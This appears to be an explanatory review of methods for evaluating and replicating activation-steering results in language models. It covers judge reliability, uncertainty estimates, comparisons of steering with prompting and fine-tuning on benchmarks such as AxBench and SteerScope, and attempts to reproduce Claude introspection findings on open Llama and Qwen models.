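Scoring free text also introduces errors. A model steered too strongly towards weddings may just repeat the word "wedding", and a judge asked only whether the text is about weddings will give it the top score. Because models become incoherent at different steering strengths, this can make the less stable model look easier to steer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* therefore counts an answer as a success only if it expresses the target and remains readable.

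Answers that never end, which Raj saw only in Llama 3.1, are harder to handle. Raj compared three answers to each prompt (one steered in each direction and one unsteered) and dropped all three if any failed to finish, which removed 12 of that model's 72 sets. The average over the remaining sets leaves out some of the worst damage, so a replication should count unfinished answers separately for each model.

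### How far judge models agree

Agreement between judges can be high for a method's average and low for single answers. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered Llama 3.2 3B to emphasise values such as social justice when discussing the climate. They had DeepSeek and GPT-4o decide 7,200 times whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasised a value more, or whether they tied. The judges agreed 59.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

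κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 33%, so κ was only 0.39.

The best method scored 15.3% with DeepSeek as the judge and 15.4% with GPT-4o, because errors on single answers largely averaged out. They averaged out less well for another of the nine methods, which scored 1.5% and ranked eighth with DeepSeek, but scored 8.1% and ranked second with GPT-4o. The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. When Pan and colleagues compared two steering methods on 50 items, one method won 40%, 48% or 66% of the time, depending on which of three phrasings they used for the question to the judge.

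Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with known answers. On one dataset, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five, because it kept making the same mistakes. Stronger judges were less biased, but the newest MiniMax model tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Running every comparison in both orders reveals this bias.

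### When the judge is replaced

The judge used in the original study may no longer be available for the replication, as with the GPT-3-based scorer for TruthfulQA. A newer version isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues tested successive upgrades within two model families on four datasets and found a statistically clear gain in only 2 of 18 comparisons, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

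*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of old answers before it scores anything that matters. If its scores differ from the old judge's only by a constant, the experimenter can correct for the difference. If it ranks the answers differently, the experimenter needs to rescore the old outputs. If it can no longer tell the answers apart, the experimenter should withhold its scores.

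A provider can also update the judge without changing its name. In August, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated a GPT-4.1 evaluation from May under a model name that didn't specify a version, so its measure of the judge's inconsistency may include the effect of an update between those dates. A local model with published weights avoids this. Pan and colleagues repeated their main comparison with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and found an improvement of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 8.1 when DeepSeek was the judge. Whichever judge a replicator uses, saving all the generated text lets someone else score the old and new models together later.

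### What human ratings add

Human raters can show whether a judge measures the intended behaviour, but many of these checks are small. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with one person on 50 outputs and found agreement of about 0.70. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three people compared 200 steered outputs with unsteered ones. The judges agreed with these raters 82% of the time on average, and between 75% and 85% of the time depending on the behaviour.

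Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* takes its judge prompts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In AxBench's check of its judge, five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. All the texts came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, so the check can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on another model's typical failures.

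Judge models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which concerns court cases rather than steering, three judge models agreed far more than three people did on how comprehensive an answer was (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 is chance). Yet each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The correlations must be low partly because that average was itself noisy.

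Gao and colleagues ran the most useful check for replication. Two people who didn't know the model or the steering strength rated 180 answers, and a third settled large disagreements. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the final human scores. But a steering result is a difference between scores, which is harder to measure accurately. The judges and the people agreed on the direction of the steering effect in only 10 of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and coefficient. A human check should therefore include the unsteered answer to every prompt and compare the change in the judges' scores with the change in the human scores.

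### Estimating the uncertainty

Comparing each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt removes much of the noise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 in both conditions and a correlation of 0.8 between them. With 100 prompts in each condition, the difference between averages has a standard error of

√(2² + 2²) / √100 = 0.28

if the prompts differ, but

√(2² + 2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / √100 = 0.13

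if they are the same.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The experimenter draws prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, then averages their paired changes. Raj did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The experimenter should redraw whatever the claim generalises over. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* redraws whole concepts, because 50 prompts about each of 20 concepts are much weaker evidence about new concepts than 1,000 independent prompts would be.

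Neither calculation accounts for the chance that a different sample of contrastive pairs would have given a better or worse vector. *Genesis Steering* (2026) addresses this by building vectors from ten random subsets of its training examples and using them as a baseline for vectors built from selected examples.

Suppose the effect varies between such vectors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the choice of prompts adds a standard error of 0.02. With a single vector, the total standard error is √(0.05² + 0.02²), or 0.054. Even unlimited prompts would reduce it only to 0.05. Averaging over five independently extracted vectors, without adding prompts, reduces the total to 0.03.

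### A positive average that hides reversals

An interval around the average still doesn't show how many inputs moved the wrong way. In this invented example, a vector for correct answers strengthens whatever the model already prefers on 100 two-choice questions:

| Questions | Log-odds of correct answer, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| 45 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

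Accuracy stays at 55% because no answer has changed, and 45% of the questions are anti-steerable. The averages still look like a clear success. The average change is 0.55 × 2.0 − 0.45 × 0.8 = +0.74, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.0, and the average probability of the correct answer rises from 0.52 to 0.59. The median change, +2.0, is even more misleading than the average change.

Yu and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in Gemma 3 4B. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, correct or wrong. If this holds more widely, the same vector will look more effective on a model that already answers more questions correctly. A replication should therefore report a histogram of the changes and the share below zero, separately for inputs where the unsteered model did and didn't show the behaviour.

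When answers are sampled free text, some apparent reversals are only noise. If every prompt has a true change of +0.5, and sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of prompts will seem to move the wrong way. Averaging four steered and four unsteered answers per prompt halves the error and reduces that share to 16%.

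## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can beat its controls on a new model and still be of little practical use, because asking the model for the behaviour might work just as well. Writing a prompt requires no contrastive pairs, no search over layers and no access to activations. Fine-tuning requires data and computing power, but afterwards the model behaves differently without further intervention. A vector that does worse than both is a poor way to control the model, though it may still help researchers understand it.

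These baselines also make a replication easier to interpret. When steering has a smaller effect in a new model, prompting can show how readily that model produces the behaviour at all. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) prompted models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A judge's average score for these traits was 95.7 out of 100 in Llama 3.1 8B but 71.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. A steered score of 70 would be far below the prompted score in Llama but close to it in Qwen.

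Prompting also helps separate the side effects of steering from those of the behaviour itself. If a vector for short answers makes a model seem less expert, a prompt asking for short answers might do the same. When both methods shorten answers by the same amount, only the harm beyond what the prompt causes should be attributed to the vector.

A fair comparison between steering and prompting requires tuning the prompt as well as the steering settings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that steering raised Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 79.5 to 92.2, while a prompt lowered it to 71.9. The steering settings came from a separate search for each concept, whereas the prompt was a short instruction. Because the model did worse with this prompt than with no prompt at all, the 20-point lead is weak evidence about how steering compares with the best prompts. It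 would be fairer to try several wordings on the questions used to choose the steering coefficient, then test the best one on held-out data.

### Comparing curves instead of single settings

Raising a steering method's coefficient usually increases both its effect and its side effects, so comparing two methods at one setting each can be inconclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A has an effect of 1.2 and side effects of 0.15, while method B has an effect of 0.8 and side effects of 0.05. We would have to measure B at other settings to find out whether it can reach an effect of 1.2 with side effects below 0.15. If it can, B is better at that level; otherwise, A is.

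Heyman and Vandeputte's results show how much the comparison between steering and prompting depends on coherence. They steered Qwen2.5 7B with a difference-of-means vector at one layer and chose a coefficient that gave the answers an average coherence of 80 out of 100. Steering scored 74.8 for the trait, compared with 71.6 for prompting, but the prompted answers were more coherent. When they lowered the coefficient until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, steering's trait score fell to 34.8.

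A capability-loss budget like Raj's compares methods at one fixed level of side effects, while a full curve shows whether their ranking changes at other levels.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark on which many researchers have since tried to outperform existing methods. For each Gemma 2 layer tested, they took 500 concepts from the labels of published sparse-autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The steered model then had to work each concept into its answers to ten everyday instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other five as the test.

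A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with O = 0 if any rating is zero. An answer that expresses the concept fully and reads well but only loosely follows the instruction has ratings of 2, 1 and 2, so it scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

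The benchmark averages these scores over answers, so its result is lower than the harmonic mean of the average ratings. For prompting on Gemma 2 9B, Heyman and Vandeputte report average ratings of 1.06, 1.86 and 1.13. The harmonic mean of those ratings is 1.27, but the average score was 1.05 because answers with uneven ratings lower it.

The prompting baseline put an instruction before the user's request, using a language model to write one for each concept. The fine-tuning baselines were full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains small added weight matrices) and LoReFT (which trains a small edit to the activations at several layers). ReFT-r1 is a steering vector that an optimiser learns from the examples.

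| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
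| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting won by a wide margin on the larger 9B model, even though it used only one wording and the strength for each steering method was selected from 14 options. The difference of means, the method behind most results in earlier sections, scored less than a third as high as prompting on that model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text but one of the worst for steering, which fits Billa's finding that a good classifier doesn't necessarily make a good steering vector.

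ReFT-r1 scored nearly as high as prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model. Its best score on the 9B model was about the same, but prompting's score was 50% higher than on the 2B model. A replication on a larger model can therefore reproduce the original steering effect exactly and still score below prompting, even if the method nearly matched prompting on the smaller model.

The training examples may have disadvantaged the difference of means. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that expressed the concept, while the others were Gemma's answers to different instructions. The vector therefore also captured differences in writing style and subject. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* later used pairs that shared an instruction and a writer. On 50 concepts in the 9B model, steering with the difference of means raised the AxBench-style score by 0.35,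 compared with 1.03 for prompting.

Setup clearly did matter for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores. SAEs then scored highest among the activation-based methods at layer 31 of the 9B model and reached about 91% of the top method's score at layer 20. Even tripled, though, the original SAE score of 0.140 would be less than half of prompting's 1.072.

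### Methods that passed prompting on AxBench

Later methods learn more from the training data than a difference of means does. RePS trains a vector to make the model prefer answers that show the concept, and researchers have also used its training objective with LoReFT. HyperSteer trains a separate network that turns a written description of the target into a steering vector. A-PSR, from Heyman and Vandeputte, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt. They report these scores at layer 20, the layer for which AxBench supplies the concepts:

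| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT with the RePS objective | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer's lead over prompting, 0.011 on the 2B model and 0.016 on the 9B model, is too small to mean much. In Heyman and Vandeputte's own breakdown, prompting scores 0.720 and 1.054, which differ from the published scores for the same baseline by 0.011 and 0.021. A-PSR's leads of 0.140 and 0.045 are larger than these discrepancies.

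A-PSR began with a comparison of a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the prompt changes the activations a great deal at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences, and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. A-PSR instead computes a separate strength for each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

where z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned numbers that determine where to apply it. Suppose that in the invented two-number model z is (2, 0), w is (0, 1), b is −2 and α is 1. The activation (1, 3) gets a strength of 1 and becomes (3, 3), while (3, 1) gets a strength of 0 and doesn't change.

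To train the method, Heyman and Vandeputte run the model on an answer with the steering prompt, then on the same answer without it. They adjust z, w and b at every layer until the activations in the second run resemble those in the first. In the persona tests, they left out answers where the prompt had failed, so A-PSR could in principle do better than the prompt it imitates.

A-PSR outscored prompting on AxBench because it expressed the concept more strongly, which raised the harmonic mean of its scores even though its answers were less relevant. On the 9B model, it scored higher than prompting on concept expression (1.20 against 1.06), but lower on relevance (1.74 against 1.86) and slightly lower on fluency (1.10 against 1.13). The relevance gap was larger on the 2B model (1.43 against 1.76).

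Heyman and Vandeputte also tested other families. On the three persona traits, at the same coherence as prompting, A-PSR clearly beat prompting in Qwen2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6) and roughly tied with it in Llama 3.2 3B (92.5 against 91.5) and Llama 3.1 8B (96.4 against 95.7). The difference of means scored between 29 and 35 in these models. The prompts were five standard instructions per trait, so better wording might have closed the gap in Qwen.

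Formatting instructions were harder to replace with a vector. The better of two versions of A-PSR beat prompting in only one of four models, Gemma 2 2B, and trailed it by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these instructions include a detail such as the number of sections, and a fixed vector for "several sections" is the same whether the user wants two or three. When such instructions were excluded, A-PSR beat prompting in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

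### SteerScope

AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope, a benchmark released in October 2026 with *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, covers many more. It compares 23 methods: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompt, LoRA, and full fine-tuning. It also includes a control built from randomly divided examples.

Of its 15 metrics, one measures how well the answer expresses the concept, again from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

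- relevance to the instruction and fluency, as in AxBench
- general ability, with tests of language understanding, knowledge, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness, two measures of social bias, and two measures of whether the model still refuses the right requests

The last three metrics measure how well the effect transfers to other languages, how much of it remains with less training data, and how much it depends on the choice of examples.

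The benchmark combines the eleven side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale, then taking an unweighted average. For example, if the relevance rating falls from 1.8 to 1.6 on its two-point scale and accuracy on a knowledge test falls from 70% to 65%, the losses are 0.10 and 0.05. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.15 / 11, or about 0.014. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one test can offset harm on another.

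In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, no activation steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also having larger composite side effects. At its best overall strength on the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points and had a composite side effect of 0.12, meaning that the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges. On the 2B model, the increase was 1.20 points and the composite side effect was 0.11.

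AxBench doesn't seem to measure most of this harm. In a smaller run with 50 concepts on the 9B model, A-PSR reduced relevance by 0.20 points and fluency by 0.10, or 0.10 and 0.05 after dividing by the range. If those losses were similar in the full test, the other nine metrics must have worsened by about 0.13 on average to give a composite of 0.12. One plausible reason is that a prompted model can ignore an instruction to mention bridges when it answers a maths question, while an edit to the activations may still affect the answer.

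The smaller run also allows a direct comparison with the claims made on AxBench. The table shows changes from the unsteered 9B model on English prompts. The "fixed" prompt has the same wording for every concept, and a language model wrote the "tailored" prompt.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
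| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In this independent test, A-PSR again beat prompting on the AxBench-style score, including on the 2B model (0.95 against 0.84). HyperSteer lost its lead, scoring below the tailored prompt on the 9B model and further below it on the 2B model (0.58 against 0.84). The test wasn't an exact repetition, because the training data were new and each method had to use one strength for all concepts. The steering methods still had a small advantage, because the researchers chose the steering strengths on the same prompts they used for the final scores.

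In SteerScope's main result, prompting had smaller side effects than A-PSR but also a smaller effect, so neither was better on both measures. Someone who needs the concept to appear as strongly as possible might accept A-PSR's larger side effects. However, the fixed prompt expressed the concept slightly more strongly than A-PSR did, though it reduced relevance more. Prompting can evidently produce strong effects too, and testing prompts from mild to insistent would give a curve of side effects against effect strength. SteerScope reports only one point for each kind of prompt.

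Weighting the side effects equally is a choice, so the researchers also tried a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model left no other method ahead of prompting on both effect and side effects. These shares dropped to 89% and 92% when most of the weight fell on a few metrics, so someone who cares about only one or two side effects could find a method that beats prompting. The check doesn't account for noise in the scores or for harms that none of the eleven metrics detects.

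### One family and one layer number

AxBench and SteerScope both use only Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so neither can show whether its ranking holds in another model family. SteerScope also applies every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, to match the published versions of several methods. That layer is proportionally much deeper in the 2B model, which has 26 layers, than in the 9B model, which has 42.

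AxBench's own results show how misleading this can be. With the difference of means, the score at layer 20 was 0.178 on the 2B model and 0.322 on the 9B model, as if the method worked almost twice as well on the larger one. At similar depths, the two models hardly differ:

| Depth | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.297 (layer 10, 38%) | 0.322 (layer 20, 48%) |
| Later | 0.178 (layer 20, 77%) | 0.158 (layer 31, 74%) |

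The same problem could explain some large differences between model sizes in SteerScope. For example, the single-layer version of A-PSR raised the AxBench-style score by 0.32 on the 2B model and by 0.93 on the 9B model. The full A-PSR edits every layer, so the choice of layer 20 doesn't affect it. A search over layers would probably improve the 2B results for the single-layer methods.

### Would the ranking hold in other models?

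The best evidence comes from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the SteerEval benchmark and uses it to compare prompting with three steering methods on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 72 targets cover personality, sentiment and language style at three levels of detail. A coarse target might be to sound enthusiastic, a medium one to use celebratory emphasis, and a fine one to include the word "hooray".

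A judge rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strengths on validation data. The table shows their results averaged over the three subjects.

| Model and target | Prompt | Prompt with 3 examples | Difference of means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, coarse | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
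| Gemma 2 9B, medium | 3.21 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, coarse | 2.75 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medium | 2.84 | 3.36 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine | 3.11 | 3.27 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coarse | 2.85 | 3.33 | 2.68 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medium | 3.12 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine | 2.72 | 3.21 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

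Prompting scored highest overall in all three families, but the size of its lead depended mostly on the target. For coarse targets, steering did about as well as a prompt without examples. For fine targets, difference-of-means steering had almost no effect, scoring 0.09 in Gemma compared with 0.07 for the unsteered model.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the results on AxBench, whose concepts are often narrow. Results from Gemma 2 9B support their explanation. In that model, the difference of means reached 30% of prompting's score on AxBench but matched prompting on SteerEval's coarse targets. However, the two benchmarks also use different training pairs and judges, so the type of target may not explain the whole difference.

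The size of the gap also depended on the model family. On fine targets, RePS scored 1.92 in Gemma but only about 1.0 in Qwen and Llama. Testing only Gemma would have made the learned vector look almost twice as good at this task as it was in the other two families. The strength of the prompting baseline varied too, since adding three examples to the prompt helped much more in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma.

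*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested AxBench concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as well as Gemma 2 9B. Prompting scored higher than the paper's new steering method on all three models, with 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama and 1.03 against 0.84 on Gemma. This is fairly strong evidence for AxBench's ranking, because the prompt was the same kind of short instruction that did badly on TruthfulQA.

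None of these tests in other families measures side effects as broadly as SteerScope. Two other 2026 benchmarks fill part of that gap, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* SteeringSafety examines how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others, from nine perspectives. FaithSteer-BENCH tests whether a method keeps its effect and preserves the model's abilities when conditions change. But FaithSteer-BENCH tests each method at one setting, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare at other strengths, and it doesn't measure harm to language quality or safety.

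### How widely side effects spread

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured changes in behaviour rather than test scores in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as being thorough or admitting uncertainty, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They then steered with each vector at five strengths, within the range that left the text intact. A judge rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and they measured the side effect on each behaviour as the slope of its rating against steering strength.

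Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically clear side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. A typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths. Random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbance alone doesn't explain these effects.

The side effects weren't always symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction didn't indicate that it would leave refusal unchanged, so experimenters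 need to measure its effect on refusal directly.

About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. A comparison with prompting is especially important here because asking a model to take more initiative would probably make its answers more elaborate too. Ong and colleagues had no prompted condition to measure that effect. Their results show that side effects are common in Gemma 3 and Qwen, but not that steering causes more of them than a prompt would.

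### Where steering has an advantage

Steering offers finer control over strength than prompting does. An experimenter can raise a coefficient from 1.0 to 1.1 but can't make an instruction 10% more insistent with the same precision. SteerScope found that some weak interventions slightly improved unrelated abilities. On a knowledge test in the 2B model, reversing the vector removed some of these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains seem to depend on the vector's direction rather than on any mild disturbance.

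Simple steering also needs little compute or data. A difference of means requires no training, and adding it while the model runs takes almost no extra compute. It reaches a large share of its full effect with only a few examples, though that effect is small. The methods that compete with prompting lose some of this advantage. A-PSR needs a separate training run for each concept, and with 24 examples instead of 144, it fell behind the tailored prompt, which needs no examples, on the 9B model (a gain of 0.91 against 1.06). LoRA gained only 0.09 with so little data.

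Learned vectors have narrowed the gap considerably. On AxBench's 9B test, the best score for a single vector at one layer rose from 0.322 with a difference of means to 0.630 with ReFT-r1 and about 0.90 with the newest methods. The comparison also depends on which methods count as steering. AxBench uses LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, while SteerScope classifies the same method as activation steering. Anyone claiming that fine-tuning beats steering therefore needs to specify which category LoReFT belongs to.

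Even simple steering vectors may do better than a prompt for some behaviours. Blas and colleagues found this for personality traits in most of the models they tested. This agrees with SteerEval, since personality is a coarse target.

The two approaches also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte added their single-layer method to prompts with formatting instructions and measured how often the models complied:

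| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | −6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | −0.2 |

Combining steering with the instruction helped in all four models, including Gemma 2 9B, where the same steering method reached only 66.1% without the instruction. A vector that performs worse than a prompt in a new model may therefore still be useful when combined with a prompt. Testing this requires comparing the combination with the best available prompt, since a clearer instruction might produce some of the same gain.

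## Repeating on open models what was found in closed ones

Some of the best-known steering results come from Claude models, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release. Outsiders can send these models text but can't read or edit their activations, so they can't rerun the original experiments. They can only try the published method on an open model. If that fails, the open model may lack the effect, or they may have guessed an undisclosed setting wrongly.

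### What outsiders have to guess

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can tell when someone is steering them. To get vectors for 50 concepts, such as bread and lightning, Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The main prompt told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the residual stream.

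A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently and claimed to detect an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect a thought.

The paper gives the prompts, the word lists and the instructions for the judge model, which is more than many steering papers do. Several things are still missing:

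- **Layer.** The best one was "about two thirds" of the way through a model whose number of layers is secret.
- **Strength.** Lindsey tried coefficients of 1, 2, 4 and 8 but doesn't give the lengths of the vectors or activations, so nobody can calculate the relative strength.
- **Token positions.** Lindsey took the vectors from the colon after "Assistant" and started the injection at a blank line before the words "Trial 1". Other chat templates have no such colon, and other tokenisers may split the blank line differently.
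- **Precision and code.** Anthropic hasn't published the numerical precision of the models or the program that made the edit.

A replicator can fill most of these gaps by searching over layers and strengths. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the problem of units by multiplying a concept vector by the length of the activation it is added to. But a thorough search takes a lot of compute on a model large enough to compare with Opus.

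### Zero successes in 400 trials

The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes injecting two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126 in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Each concept was tested at five strengths with two versions of the prompt, making 20 combinations with 20 trials each. None of the 400 injection trials met Lindsey's criteria, and none of the 80 trials without an injection gave a false alarm.

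If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 14% for the 20 trials of one combination and 0.7% for all 400 trials, but the 0.7% applies to the average over the 20 combinations. A model that succeeded 14% of the time at one combination and never at the others would average exactly 0.7%. Opus reached 20% only at its best setting, so 14% is the fairer comparison. If Llama's true rate at any one combination were 20%, the 20 trials there would have produced at least one success 99% of the time, so the test is good evidence that Llama didn't match Opus at the settings tried.

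Failures with "love" and "all caps" are much weaker evidence about other concepts. Suppose a model always succeeds with a fifth of all concepts and never with the rest. Its success rate is 20%, but two concepts chosen at random will both fail 64% of the time, however many times each is tested. Success does vary this much between concepts in real models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. The model reported an injection in 97% of trials for "trees" and in none for "monuments". Neither "love" nor "all caps" is among the 50 words behind Lindsey's 20%, and "all caps" comes from a set of examples that Lindsey describes as cherry-picked.

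The vectors may also have failed to steer Llama. At low strengths the answers were coherent but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths they mentioned it in gibberish such as long runs of "caps caps caps". If no strength makes a model talk coherently about a concept, the experiment can't show whether the model would have noticed it. Macar and colleagues use a check that would help here. They begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and see whether it completes the sentence correctly. A null result is much more informative when the model passes this check but denies detecting anything.

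The author acknowledges that the small number of concepts, the 8-bit weights or differences in the injection code may have caused the failure. The author also tried layers 70, 90 and 100 and a finer range of strengths, again without success. All of these layers are more than halfway through the model, where Lindsey's description suggests looking.

### A larger test on the same model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) got a positive result from the same Llama model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, at eight layers of Llama 3.1 405B and 15 layers of Qwen3 235B. Llama claimed to detect a thought in 31.7% of coherent answers after injection at layer 30 and in 4.3% after injection at layer 70. It named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent answers at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80.

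Layer 30 is only a quarter of the way through Llama, so copying the depth that worked in Opus meant testing the wrong part of the model. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 coherent answers would include only about three correct ones. The earlier null result is therefore close to what we would expect for those layers from Lederman and Mahowald's figures, and it doesn't show that Llama can't do the task.

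Lederman and Mahowald's percentages aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's, because they left out incoherent answers, while Lindsey counted them as failures. If half of Llama's answers at layer 30 were coherent, a 12.9% success rate among those would be about 6% of all trials. Their judge model also accepted loosely related words, such as "weather" for "lightning". Llama's success rate by Lindsey's standard is therefore probably well below 13%.

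Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald showed each steered model a transcript of another model and asked whether the other model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered models said yes about the other model as often as about themselves. Detection was more convincing in Qwen's earlier layers, where it said yes more often about itself than about the other model. Even there, at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it could feel its hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

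Ordinary questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, hardly revealed the bias towards answering yes, but Lindsey used only such questions to rule it out. Nobody outside Anthropic can test whether Opus would pass stricter checks.

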